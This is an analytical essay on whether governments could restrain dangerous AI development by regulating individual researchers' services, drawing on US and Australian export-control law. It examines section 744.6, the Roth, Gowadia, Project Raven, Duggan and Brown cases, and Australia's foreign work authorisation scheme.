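# Regulating individual researchers' services as a way to govern dangerous AI

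## What it means to regulate a researcher's services

Governments can try to restrain dangerous AI development by regulating the companies that build AI systems, the chips those companies use, or the people who do the technical work. The last approach uses *services rules*, which bind individuals by forbidding, licensing or setting conditions on the work they do for others, whatever object or document that work involves. American export law has contained such rules for decades. According to CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University, a US citizen who helps develop a biological weapon anywhere in the world without a license breaks one of them, even if all the technology involved is foreign or freely available. Few services rules concern AI research, so most of the evidence about how they work comes from other fields, including arms exports, nuclear engineering, chip manufacturing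 and the licensed professions.

### Why most rules attach to chips and companies

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides the process into four stages. Developers set goals for the model, gather and prepare data, choose a machine-learning method, and then train the model. People make the decisions at every stage. During training, chips do the calculations that adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

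An AI model's performance depends on data, algorithms and computing power (compute), but *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on weapons controls, describes how compute came to look like the most important input. Researchers found that more compute reliably produced better general-purpose models. Work on Chinchilla, a family of language models, then showed that each compute budget has a best balance between model size and the amount of training text. That encouraged people to think of the budget as the limit on what a developer could achieve.

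Compute is also easy to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike model capabilities and training data. Inspectors can find data centers, customs officers can stop shipments of chips, and anyone with access can count the processors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly contrasts chips, which are physical goods, with models, which are software that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Export agencies already know how to set technical thresholds, license shipments above them and audit the buyers. Companies are convenient to regulate too, since a frontier developer has an address, accounts, lawyers and a lot to lose.

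Expertise has none of these advantages for a regulator, because border officials cannot measure it and researchers take it with them when they leave the country.

### Bans, licenses and professional duties

A services rule can be a ban, a license requirement or a professional duty. Under a ban, nobody the rule covers may do the work for anyone. Under a license requirement, they may do it only after an official approves the particular job or client. A professional duty comes with a status, such as an engineer's license or a security clearance. It applies in every job the holder takes, and they can lose the status if they breach it.

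Bans and license requirements are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. The main American services rule is section 744.6 of the Commerce Department's export regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR). It prohibits unlicensed "support" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for missiles, and for military-intelligence bodies in countries including China and Russia, though the countries covered vary by activity. This is formally a license requirement, but it is a ban for most engineers who would need a license, because officials must refuse applications to support the weapons programs if the help would make a material contribution, and they start from a presumption of refusal if the client is a military-intelligence body.

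### The legal vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two sets of American regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items on the U.S. Munitions List.

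BIS's definition of a **US person** for section 744.6 includes citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals (such as refugees), companies organized under US law, and "any person in the United States." A Chinese doctoral student in Boston is therefore a US person until she moves home. The arms regulations use the term more narrowly. Their definition, as given on the University of Washington's *U.S. Person* page, has no clause for people who are merely present in the country.

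Under the arms regulations, a **defense service** means helping or training foreign persons to make or use a listed military item, at any stage from design to destruction. The eCFR's *Defense service* entry also includes giving foreign persons controlled technical data, and military training of foreign forces, regular or irregular. The help counts whether it happens in the United States or abroad. Brown University's *Defense Services* guidance warns faculty that using even published research results to train or aid a foreign military unit counts as a defense service.

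Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a **deemed export**, meaning that it counts as sending the material abroad. BIS's *Export* definition treats the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency as the destination. A conversation can be enough, because BIS's *Release* definition covers oral and written exchanges as well as letting someone look at an item. The doctoral student in Boston therefore counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled designs, but as a US person when she does work for somebody else.

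A **catch-all control** applies to an export because of its end use or end user, whether or not the item is on a control list. Most export rules apply to listed items. The American catch-all controls date from the early 1990s and cover, for instance, any US-origin software that an exporter knows will go into a missile. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and CSET notes that an exporter who deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. BIS can also notify a person that a planned transaction needs a license. Other countries also have catch-all controls, typically for weapons of mass destruction and for military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo.

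The fundamental research exclusion exempts technology and software from American export controls if they result from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A company that keeps its training methods secret loses the exclusion for them.

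The exclusion protects information, while a services rule restricts work, so the exclusion does not necessarily limit the rule. CSET argued that controls on US persons apply even where the underlying technology comes from fundamental research, and that they raise no problem of prior restraint (a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken) because they regulate conduct. The claim about prior restraint is contested, and the claim about fundamental research is now only partly right. The weapons and military-intelligence prohibitions in section 744.6 contain no exception for published science, but its newer provisions on chip plants, in the eCFR text of August 2026, exempt published information and the results of fundamental research.

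The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export violations sets a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties, which apply only to willful violations, go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Department of Justice (2024) takes its test for willfulness from *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision. Under that test, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but they need not show that the defendant knew which law it broke.

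Civil liability can require much less. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected FedEx's challenge to the department's practice of holding it strictly liable for aiding illegal exports, meaning without proof of knowledge. FedEx had already paid $370,000 and $500,000 to settle charges over shipments it had carried. The court's review was narrow because Congress has barred the usual kind of challenge to such decisions, so FedEx had to show that the department had flagrantly exceeded its authority.

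The standard in Section 744.6 falls between strict liability and willfulness, because "support" includes only work that a person knows may assist a prohibited use. An engineer who knows that her client is a military-intelligence agency can be fined even if she has never heard of export law. She can be imprisoned only if prosecutors prove that she knew she was breaking the law.

### One engineer under two kinds of rule

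Suppose an engineer named Lena Ortiz, a US citizen, specializes in reducing the number of chips that large training runs need. A laboratory in Beijing that works for Chinese military intelligence hires her for three months, and she knows who its client is. She takes no laptop or documents with her. She works from published papers and her own skill, and writes new code on the laboratory's machines.

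An item rule has little to apply to here, because Ortiz has shipped nothing, her skill is not itself an item, and the Commerce regulations don't cover published information. If she had emailed the laboratory unpublished source code from her last job, that would have been an export, and she might have needed a license because of what the code was or who was receiving it.

The missing laptop makes no difference under the services rule. Section 744.6 defines "support" to include performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist a military-intelligence end user. Ortiz needed a license before she started, and she almost certainly would not have got one.

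If Ortiz's client were instead an ordinary commercial AI company in Beijing, with no link to weapons or intelligence that she knows of, Section 744.6 would not apply either. It lists weapons, military intelligence and advanced chip production, but not the training of AI models. Ortiz could therefore help the company build the most capable model in the world without needing a license under that section. A services rule aimed at dangerous AI would have to specify the kind of AI work it covers, which a rule about helping a foreign spy agency did not have to do.

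Regulators have tried before to fit personal knowledge into item rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), using "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad still counted as a release of technology. The current definition drops that phrase but still covers inspection and oral or written exchanges. By contrast, the arms regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) excluded mere travel abroad by someone who knew technical data.

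### The argument for targeting people

The argument for regulating services starts from the Ortiz problem. If skill can cross a border without a controlled object, a government that controls only objects won't regulate that transfer.

Algorithmic progress makes the gap more serious. When researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with less compute, a chip limit that once stopped a dangerous project no longer does. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight compute limits would dramatically slow the search for such improvements. It recommends combining compute caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research itself to hold back progress for more than a few months. One option it describes is tracking researchers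 and interviewing them regularly about their work. It adds that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret program might struggle to hide their absence.

Barnett and Scher (2025) put the idea most directly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the capacity to halt frontier AI development. They write that most proposals for controlling AI rely on compute and on security against theft, and that policymakers have neglected human expertise, which they call "a critical node". They suggest steering key researchers toward safer work, changing immigration law to attract experts to cooperating countries, and finding ways to check what experts are working on without exposing everything else they do. The paper is a research agenda, though, and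 a few lines later Barnett and Scher ask whether experts really are a key node or whether AI will have made them largely obsolete by then.

Rules on human researchers become less effective as AI systems take over research tasks, and *The Closing Window* concedes that automated AI research would make them far less effective. Researchers can also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. The case for regulating researchers is strongest while progress still depends on a small number of people and most of them live where a government can regulate them.

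The first objection is that employers, not individual researchers, mostly decide what gets built. A company sets the research program, buys the chips, and can usually replace an engineer who refuses to take part, so a government that wants to stop a project might do better to target the company. BIS seems to have accepted something like this for chips. The eCFR text exempts individual Americans from the chip-plant provisions when they work for a company based in the United States or one of a list of partner countries, unless Chinese or certain other restricted owners hold a majority of it. A freelancer may therefore need a license to do a task for one client but not to do the same task for another.

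Employers do not always control what their employees do, however. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Declines Prosecution of Company for Employee's Unlawful Export* (2025) describes an employee of the research contractor USRA who knowingly sent Army-developed aviation software to a Chinese university on a restricted list. He pleaded guilty and received a 20-month sentence, while the Justice Department declined to prosecute USRA. A rule that bound only employers would not have applied to him.

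### Five questions for any services rule

Services rules come from such different fields that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** It may be citizens wherever they live, everyone inside a country, or only the holders of a license. Ortiz stays bound in Beijing because she is a citizen. A foreign colleague who had worked beside her in California would generally be free once he left.

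2. **Which act triggers it?** The trigger can be a task, a client or a purpose. Section 744.6 depends heavily on purpose, which works when the purpose is a nerve agent and less well when the same training method could go into a chatbot or a weapon.

3. **How does anyone notice a breach?** Even transfers of software are much harder for authorities to see than shipments, and SIPRI says that enforcement has to rely on methods such as specialized audits with digital forensics. Advice given in a room leaves less behind than a file does. The Commerce Department can subpoena records and testimony and run undercover investigations, but it first needs a reason to suspect someone.

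4. **What is the penalty?** A fine that a large company would barely notice could ruin an individual. Losing the right to export, on the other hand, can cripple a trading firm and mean nothing to a programmer.

5. **What lawful work do people give up?** Part of the loss is work the rule covers but had no need to. The rest is the *chilling effect*, lawful activity that people abandon because they fear punishment or cannot tell where the rule ends. A phrase like "may assist or benefit" invites it. Ortiz might turn down the harmless commercial client as well, because she cannot find out who that company's customers are.

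## A professor convicted over military research: United States v. Roth

In September 2008 a jury in Knoxville, Tennessee, convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor of electrical engineering, of violating the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the arms regulations. He had taken military research data to China, but most of the charges were for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students in the United States work with results from an Air Force project. *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Kidwell's history for the Air Force's investigative service, calls it the first conviction for a deemed export. The work was ordinary university research, so the case is a good test of how such rules treat a researcher who does not think of himself as an exporter.

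### The drone contract

Roth studied plasma, a gas that carries electric charge. He and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had published a paper on how plasma devices can change the flow of air, and the Air Force wanted to use the effect to steer small military drones without mechanical flaps. Sherman was a principal of Atmospheric Glow Technologies (AGT), a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a small stake. In 2004, AGT won the contract to design the devices, called plasma actuators. It then won a second contract to test them. Golden (2012) reported in *Why the Professor Went to Prison* that the second contract was worth $749,751 and that AGT gave Roth and the university a subcontract worth $73,000 a year.

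The Sixth Circuit's appeal decision, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), lists several signs Roth had that the work was restricted. Sherman told him that the money came from a defense research category called 6.2, which Roth knew implied export controls. Roth also signed the subcontract, which stated that the second phase was export-controlled and incorporated rules keeping foreign nationals off the project.

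He nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected, and they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at AGT while Dai worked at the university without it. The arrangement lasted about two months. According to *Government's Trial Brief* (Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, 2008), from July 2005 Bonds emailed Dai every weekly report he produced, with Roth's consent. That autumn AGT installed a "Force Stand" in Roth's laboratory to measure the small forces that actuators produce. Dai used it routinely, and Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian graduate student, got a tour and a detailed explanation of how it worked.

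### How the breach came to light

Roth's own request for an export license brought the violation to light. In the spring of 2006, Dai was about to graduate and Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him, but AGT refused. On May 5, Roth took the dispute to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, and asked her to seek a license for Nourgostar. During that conversation, she learned that Dai had been working on the project for a year without a license. Nothing in the prosecutors' chronology suggests that anyone in government had noticed before then.

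Roth told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was already public. She disagreed. On May 8 she emailed him the export clause from the contract and warned him not to disclose anything about the project on his upcoming lecture trip to China. AGT's managers gave him the same warning on May 12.

Roth left for China within days, carrying a printed weekly report, a thumb drive of more project reports, and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal that AGT had submitted to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and all but one of the proposal's pages had an export-control marking. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but Roth asked Dai to send him a draft paper containing project data, and Dai sent it through the email account of a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai.

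Meanwhile, the university had alerted the FBI, customs and the State Department, according to Golden. Customs officers inspected Roth's luggage in Detroit when he came home on May 26. His papers included a copy of Witherspoon's warning, Dedrick and colleagues wrote.

The May 2008 indictment contained one count of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal export and one of wire fraud. The wire fraud count alleged that Roth had deprived the state of Tennessee of his honest services. Eight of the export counts were for reports that Dai had received by email, and another treated Dai's supervised work on the Force Stand as a defense service. Nearly every count concerned a document or a machine that prosecutors could show a jury, although the regulations also covered oral disclosure.

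The jury found him guilty on every count. In July 2009 the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He remained free during his appeals, entered prison in January 2012 and left in February 2015.

### Why early laboratory data counted

Congress has barred courts from reviewing whether an item belongs on the Munitions List, so the appeal judges could decide only whether Roth's data and the Force Stand fitted the list's wording. The 2010 version covered drones "specifically designed, modified, or equipped for military purposes", equipment specifically designed for those drones, and technical data directly related to them. Technical data meant information required for design, development, or any of a long series of other activities.

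Roth argued that his work had not yet involved anything on the list. The project plan at the time called for tests on commercially available aircraft, which the list did not cover, and he had left before anyone fitted an actuator to any aircraft.

The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument. The judges held that the definition must apply to the early phases of a project because it names design and development as well as production. Roth admitted that all the data were meant for eventual military use, and he did not deny that they would be controlled once the actuators were on a military drone. The judges wrote that he seemed to think barriers between the stages kept earlier work from being controlled too, but they found no such barriers in the regulations. The Force Stand was also covered, because AGT had built it to collect data for a military project.

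On this reasoning, a measurement's legal status depends far more on the project's purpose than on the physics. Golden reported that at least half a dozen countries were studying plasma actuators and that the arms regulations did not mention the technology. Similar measurements made by Roth for a civilian sponsor might well have been open science. Purpose is a fairly clear test for researchers who have read their military contracts.

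The arms regulations exempt information in the public domain, and Roth has always maintained that the exemption covered his work, but the court did not decide his appeal on that basis. Courts have addressed these points more fully in other cases. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for trying to export technical data to China, noting that the jury instructions had required the government to prove that the documents were not public. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit held that the export control system did not violate due process, but it threw out the Munitions List convictions because the trial judge had not let the jury decide one element of the offense.

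### What Roth had to know

The Act makes only willful violations a crime. Roth asked the trial judge to tell the jury that he was guilty only if he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The judge refused and told the jurors that they could convict only if Roth intended to do something he knew was unlawful, and that a mistake or a good-faith belief that the conduct was legal was not enough.

The Sixth Circuit had never defined willfulness under the Act, and other appeals courts disagreed about what it meant. The First, Second, Third and Fourth Circuits required only that the defendant knew the export was unlawful. The Eighth, in a 1987 case, appeared to require knowledge that the items were on the list. In Roth's case, the Sixth Circuit took the majority view, relying on *Bryan*, a Supreme Court firearms decision. Burns (2011), an export lawyer, called that view the looser one.

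The Supreme Court has required knowledge of the specific law in some tax and banking cases, because those statutes are so technical that honest people can break them by accident. The Sixth Circuit thought arms exports were different, since only educated people with unusual access to military technology can make such exports. That description fits an arms dealer better than a professor. Emailing a weekly report to a research assistant is routine academic work, and it was unlawful here because of the project's military purpose and the assistant's nationality. The Supreme Court declined to hear Roth's case in 2011.

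The standard protects researchers who honestly misread the rules. According to Fox News' *Ex-professor gets 4 years for passing U.S. military secrets*, Roth testified that he did not believe he had broken the law. Jurors who believed him should have acquitted, but they had good reasons to doubt him. In October 2004 Roth had written that the project was subject to export controls. He later told the FBI that the university's policy against discriminating among foreign students "would essentially trump" those controls, which suggests he thought the controls applied.

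Prosecutors could use all this to prove what Roth knew without showing that he understood the list. They needed other evidence to prove that the list covered the data. They planned to call a technical expert to explain each item and a State Department official to testify that the list covered it. They also had department certificates for the reports, the draft paper and the Force Stand. A researcher could not have looked up a weekly report in the regulations and found it listed there.

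In practice, researchers often treat the compliance officer's reading of the law as the rule. She can be wrong, but ignoring her written warning creates evidence of willfulness. She also has an incentive to read the list broadly, because a violation will cause her trouble and a missed research opportunity probably won't.

The standard can also make it risky to ask. Roth's request to Witherspoon exposed the breach and produced some of the best evidence against him. But keeping quiet would not have protected him, because the jury also convicted him on the counts about Dai's reports, which concerned conduct before Witherspoon's warning. Sherman, who later admitted that he had deliberately ignored signs that the research should be restricted to Americans, also went to prison.

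Roth's knowledge was hardest to establish for the DARPA proposal, because he said that he never opened the file and could not have known what was in it until he got home. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction on circumstantial evidence. Roth knew that the proposal's underlying technology was controlled. He had also discussed controlled Boeing information with Sherman, and the judges inferred that this discussion was connected to the project or the proposal. A researcher's familiarity with a project can thus support a finding that he knew what was in an unopened file.

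### Whether punishing Roth added anything

AGT, which had 25 employees, sought bankruptcy protection in March 2008. In August it pleaded guilty to ten violations, admitting that it knew Dai was receiving project information without State Department approval, as the Export Law Blog reported. The U.S. Department of Justice lists AGT's punishment as a $25,000 fine and a $4,000 assessment.

Sherman, whom prosecutors charged separately, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and testified against Roth. Sherman was sentenced to 14 months and served about a year. He also lost the right to work on federal contracts, and in 2011 he filed for bankruptcy with debts of almost $400,000, mainly student loans. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported the violations, and said it had neither known about nor condoned them.

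If the law had bound only companies, the case would have ended with a small fine for a bankrupt firm. The law would also not have covered some of what Roth did on his own. AGT refused to have Nourgostar on the project, and the university told Roth that he needed its approval to present Dai's results. Despite these warnings, he emailed Nourgostar the draft paper in August 2007.

It is less clear that he needed to go to prison. Excluding him from federal contracts, as happened to Sherman, would have stopped him from getting new military data, though not from using the files he already had. According to Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009), the judge said Roth's conduct could have harmed national security. But the FBI conceded in a 2011 report that nobody knew how China had used the information. The main argument for a prison sentence was therefore deterrence.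 In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, an assistant attorney general described the sentence as a warning to anyone who knowingly disclosed restricted military data.

University administrators noticed the case. Golden found that representatives of more than 75 universities had attended government presentations about it, and the University of Arizona included it in compulsory training for people on export-controlled projects. This does not show whether illegal transfers became rarer. Some lawful work was also being lost. At a Notre Dame flow-physics center where six of the eight projects were export-controlled, the director turned away applicants from the Middle East because getting them approved, or confining them to basic research, was "just too difficult". Golden does not attribute that policy to Roth's conviction, and the licensing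 burden alone could explain it.

In 2012 Golden described Roth as the only professor or university administrator prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, which was then 36 years old. Thomas Butler of Texas Tech had earlier received a 24-month sentence in a case that included exporting plague bacteria to Tanzania, but those export charges came under Commerce Department regulations, according to Mondaq's *Export Customs Trade Enforcement Highlights*. No later count of academics charged under the Act seems to exist. Golden added that universities that disclose violations usually receive only a warning. Until at least 2012, then, professors had very little chance of being prosecuted, and any deterrent effect on them had to come from the severity of Roth's sentence.

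### The B-2 engineer

Noshir Gowadia's case is closer to the example of Lena Ortiz, the engineer who takes her skill to Beijing. Gowadia had worked at Northrop on the propulsion system of the B-2 stealth bomber. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*, he made six trips to China between 2003 and 2005 to help develop an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for infrared-guided missiles to detect. He designed the nozzle, helped with the tests and analyzed the data. China had paid him at least $110,000 by the time of his arrest.

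Gowadia clearly provided a defense service, because he did new engineering work for a foreign weapons program. But his 32-year sentence doesn't measure how American courts punish services alone, since the jury also convicted him of passing classified information, laundering money and filing false tax returns. There was also less doubt that he acted willfully than there was with Roth. Gowadia had held a security clearance until 1997 and hid his foreign income behind entities that included a supposed children's charity in Liechtenstein, while Roth had argued openly with his university's export officer.

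### What the government would have to list to reach AI

The definitions the Sixth Circuit applied would already cover some AI research. If a team develops software specifically to fly a military drone, its early experiments are probably technical data, as Roth's were, and a foreign student could not work on them without a license.

A general-purpose language model, by contrast, is not designed specifically for military use. To bring Roth's charge against frontier AI researchers, the government would have to put the models themselves on the Munitions List. The entry would need a test other than military design, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a measured ability to do something dangerous. Courts could not review the decision to list the models.

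The Sixth Circuit's reasoning about early stages would then greatly broaden the entry. Unpublished results from small test runs could count as technical data if developers needed them to build a listed model, and showing them to a foreign colleague, even in the same office, would be an export. Helping a foreign company design such a model would be a defense service, so Ortiz would need a license even for her ordinary commercial client in Beijing.

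Willfulness would be harder to prove than it was against Roth, who knew from the contract that his data were meant for a military drone. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train small models may not know whether anyone will use it to train a listed one. Unless someone had warned her, prosecutors would struggle to show that she knew she was breaking the law.

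## Pilots and hackers charged for working for foreign governments

Most of the charges against Roth concerned reports he had shared or equipment a student had used. American prosecutors have also used the Arms Export Control Act against people whose foreign clients mainly wanted their skill. Three former intelligence and military employees helped run hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors accuse two former military pilots, Daniel Duggan and Gerald Brown, of training Chinese airmen. The clients had allegedly received years of work before charges were brought.

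### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking unit in Abu Dhabi that spied for the Emirati government and employed former staff of American intelligence agencies. An American contractor ran it at first, under a State Department license that barred it from targeting Americans. An Emirati company, DarkMatter, then took over the work and hired many of the contractor's people. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke joined DarkMatter as senior managers in 2016 and never got a license, despite explicit warnings that Americans working there would need one.

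Over nearly four years, the three supervised a team that built two systems, Karma and Karma 2, which could break into a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything. The Munitions List covers some electronic systems designed to gather intelligence, so prosecutors treated the managers' support and supervision as a defense service, whether or not they had handed over any documents.

Much of what the public knows about the unit comes from Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst who worked there and left after learning that it was spying on Americans. She told her story to journalists, who published it in January 2019. The FBI was already investigating, but prosecutors filed charges only in September 2021, more than five years after the managers had joined DarkMatter.

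Prosecutors charged the men with conspiring to violate the arms export rules and to commit computer fraud. The case never reached trial because prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to a settlement. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. They also had to cooperate with the FBI, give up their security clearances and accept a lifetime ban on new American ones. The settlement barred them from jobs that involved breaking into computer networks or providing defense services, and it restricted their work for certain Emirati organizations.

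The job limits probably did more than the payments to prevent a repeat, because they stopped the men from selling the same service to another government. They still allowed other security work, and ExpressVPN, a privacy company, kept Gericke on as chief information officer. Prosecutors could separate banned work from permitted work because attacking a network is recognizably different from defending one. That would be harder with an AI researcher, whose methods may suit both harmless and dangerous models.

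Project Raven is the closest of these cases to AI research because the service was software development, but it is a weak precedent. The men settled, so no judge decided whether managing a team of hackers is a defense service. They had also received warnings, which would have made willfulness unusually easy to prove.

### Daniel Duggan's fourteen-year case

Duggan left the US Marines, moved to Australia in 2002 and became an Australian citizen. He worked for a recreational flying business called Top Gun Tasmania before moving to China in 2013, according to Agence France-Presse's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026). The United States accuses him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between November 2009 and November 2012. The alleged training included aircraft carrier takeoffs and landings, according to the US Department of Justice's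 *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026). Duggan denies the allegations and calls them "political posturing", as The Independent's *Ex-US Marine loses extradition appeal over Chinese pilot training allegations* (2026) reported.

Emails to a Chinese recruiter named Su Bin drew investigators' attention to Duggan because Su had been involved in hacking American defense contractors, Agence France-Presse reported. Su pleaded guilty in 2016. Prosecutors charged Duggan in September 2017, almost five years after the alleged training ended. He was then living in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

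Australian police arrested Duggan in October 2022, shortly after he came back. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (2026), the United States formally requested his extradition that December, a magistrate found him eligible for surrender in May 2024, and the attorney-general ordered it in December 2024. Justice James Stellios dismissed Duggan's challenge on April 16, 2026.

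On December 4, 2026, officers took Duggan from prison to Sydney airport, but a last-minute court action halted the handover and he went back to prison. Another Federal Court judge has barred the attorney-general from surrendering him before 5 p.m. on December 11, the day the court is due to consider the case. Duggan now argues that Australia missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him, according to one of Agence France-Presse's sources.

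He has therefore spent more than four years in custody without a trial on the charges. Three of the four counts carry up to 20 years each, so he could face a much longer sentence if convicted. But an acquittal would not give him back those years or the money spent on his failed appeal, which his wife says cost more than $500,000, according to SBS's *US pilot Daniel Duggan set to be extradited from Australia*.

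If the allegations are true, the Chinese military still has the skills it was taught. Pilots who learned carrier landings by 2012 have had 14 years to practice them and teach others. A late prosecution can punish the instructor and might discourage the next one, but a government has to act before the lessons start if it wants to keep a skill from spreading.

### Whether the training had to be a crime in Australia

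Duggan's main defense in April was *dual criminality*, the principle that a country extradites people only for conduct that is criminal in both countries. The treaty between Australia and the United States requires an offense to be "punishable under the laws in both" by more than a year in prison. The American request relied on Australian offenses that came into force on June 30, 2018, more than five years after the alleged training ended.

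Duggan argued that the conduct had to be a crime in both countries when it happened, because an act cannot be punishable if the law permitted it at the time. He added that both legal systems disapprove of retroactive criminal laws, so the two governments were unlikely to have agreed to extradition on that basis.

Stellios agreed that the treaty requires dual criminality but found that it sets no date for the test. Under Australia's extradition statute, the test is whether the conduct would have been an offense when the request arrived, which in this case was December 2022. Stellios also noted that the treaty's original text required an offense to have been criminal in both countries when it was committed, but only if the offense predated the treaty. A 1990 protocol set that provision aside for later requests. The negotiators evidently knew how to write the rule Duggan wanted but did not apply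 it to offenses committed after the treaty.

This reading of the treaty is plausible, but it doesn't settle the complaint about fairness. The attorney-general did not try to show that any Australian offense covered the training at the time, so the court proceeded as if none had. But Duggan would be tried under American law, and the American license requirement already existed in 2009 and applied to him for as long as he was a US citizen. An opinion piece in Michael West Media argues that he was an Australian citizen outside American jurisdiction at the time of the alleged acts. Acquiring a second citizenship doesn't by itself end the first, so that argument depends on whether and when he gave up his American citizenship.

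According to the same piece, the British government found that British pilots who had worked alongside Duggan had broken no British law. If that is right, an American and a British instructor could have taught the same class in South Africa, and only the American would have needed a license.

A ban on helping foreign AI projects would run into the same problem in any country without a matching offense. Researchers could do the work there, or move there afterwards, and the local courts might refuse to extradite them. The April ruling makes this easier to fix, at least between Australia and the United States. Australia could pass a matching law after the work was done and still extradite the researcher, as long as the law was in force when the American request arrived.

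### Gerald Brown and the same recruiter

Brown served in the US Air Force for more than 24 years and left active duty in 1996 as a major. He later taught American pilots on simulators of the A-10 attack aircraft and the F-35 fighter. The US Department of Justice alleges that in August 2023 he began arranging a contract to train Chinese military pilots, through an associate who negotiated with Su Bin. Su had already served a nearly four-year sentence for the hacking conspiracy. Brown allegedly listed his objective on his résumé as "Instructor Fighter Pilot".

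He flew to China in December 2023. On his first day there, according to the complaint, he answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours. He stayed until early February 2026, and agents arrested him in Indiana on February 25. The department's announcement quotes his messages but does not explain how investigators obtained them or when they first learned of the job. Little seems to have been published about the case since the arrest, and the charges remain allegations.

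Enforcement was far quicker than in Duggan's case, mainly because Brown came home and did not have to be extradited. He was arrested two and a half years after the first alleged negotiations. By then, the Chinese air force had allegedly had his services for more than two years. American officials could not have arrested him in China even if they had known what he was doing from the first day.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that a few well-publicized prosecutions will deter others. Brown allegedly started negotiating about ten months after Duggan's arrest became international news. One case can't show how many other pilots turned down such offers, but a sealed indictment followed by years of extradition hearings is a weak warning to someone who plans to live in China anyway.

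Su's part in both cases suggests that recruiters are easier for investigators to find than instructors. He had a criminal record in the United States, and the Commerce Department had put him and his company on its list of restricted parties in 2014. But an AI researcher recruited through a job advertisement or an old classmate may never deal with anyone the FBI is watching.

### Asking for permission first

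American law requires a license before this sort of work begins, but in the Raven and pilot cases that requirement served mainly as grounds for prosecution afterwards. Australia has tried to rely more on the permission requirement itself. AAP's *Beefed up security laws aim to prevent military leaks* reported that the Australian government introduced a new law after allegations that China had tried to recruit Western pilots. The offenses in that law, the Parliament of Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* (2024), took effect that August.

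The act's strictest rules apply to former defense staff, meaning people who served in the full-time forces or worked as civilians for the defense department or the submarine agency. They need a permit, called a foreign work authorisation, to do any work for a foreign military or government body, including many state-controlled companies, even if the work uses nothing they learned in their old job. Other citizens and permanent residents need a permit only to give training in military tactics or in items on Australia's military export list. Doing any of this work without a required permit carries up to 20 years in prison, even if it is done abroad.

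Two ministerial orders narrow the rule. One exempts certain countries, including Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets (SAMS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The other sets a time limit for each former role. For some jobs, the person's knowledge is outdated enough after a year that the stricter rule no longer applies, though the training rule still does.

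Applying is free, but applicants can't start work until they receive a decision, and the Australian Department of Defence doesn't guarantee one by any particular date. The minister must refuse a permit if they reasonably believe the work would harm Australia's security, defense or international relations. A permit lasts at most three years and can carry conditions, and breaching a condition is a separate offense punishable by up to five years in prison. Anyone facing refusal gets at least 14 days to respond and can later go to a tribunal. But the government may withhold its reasons on security grounds, which makes a refusal hard to contest.

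This leaves an honest applicant clearly better off than Roth was. A retired officer doesn't have to work out whether a lecture counts as controlled technical data, because the question is mostly who the client is. Prosecutors benefit too, because they don't have to prove that a former staff member's work revealed a secret, and a defendant who claims to have had a permit must point to some evidence of it.

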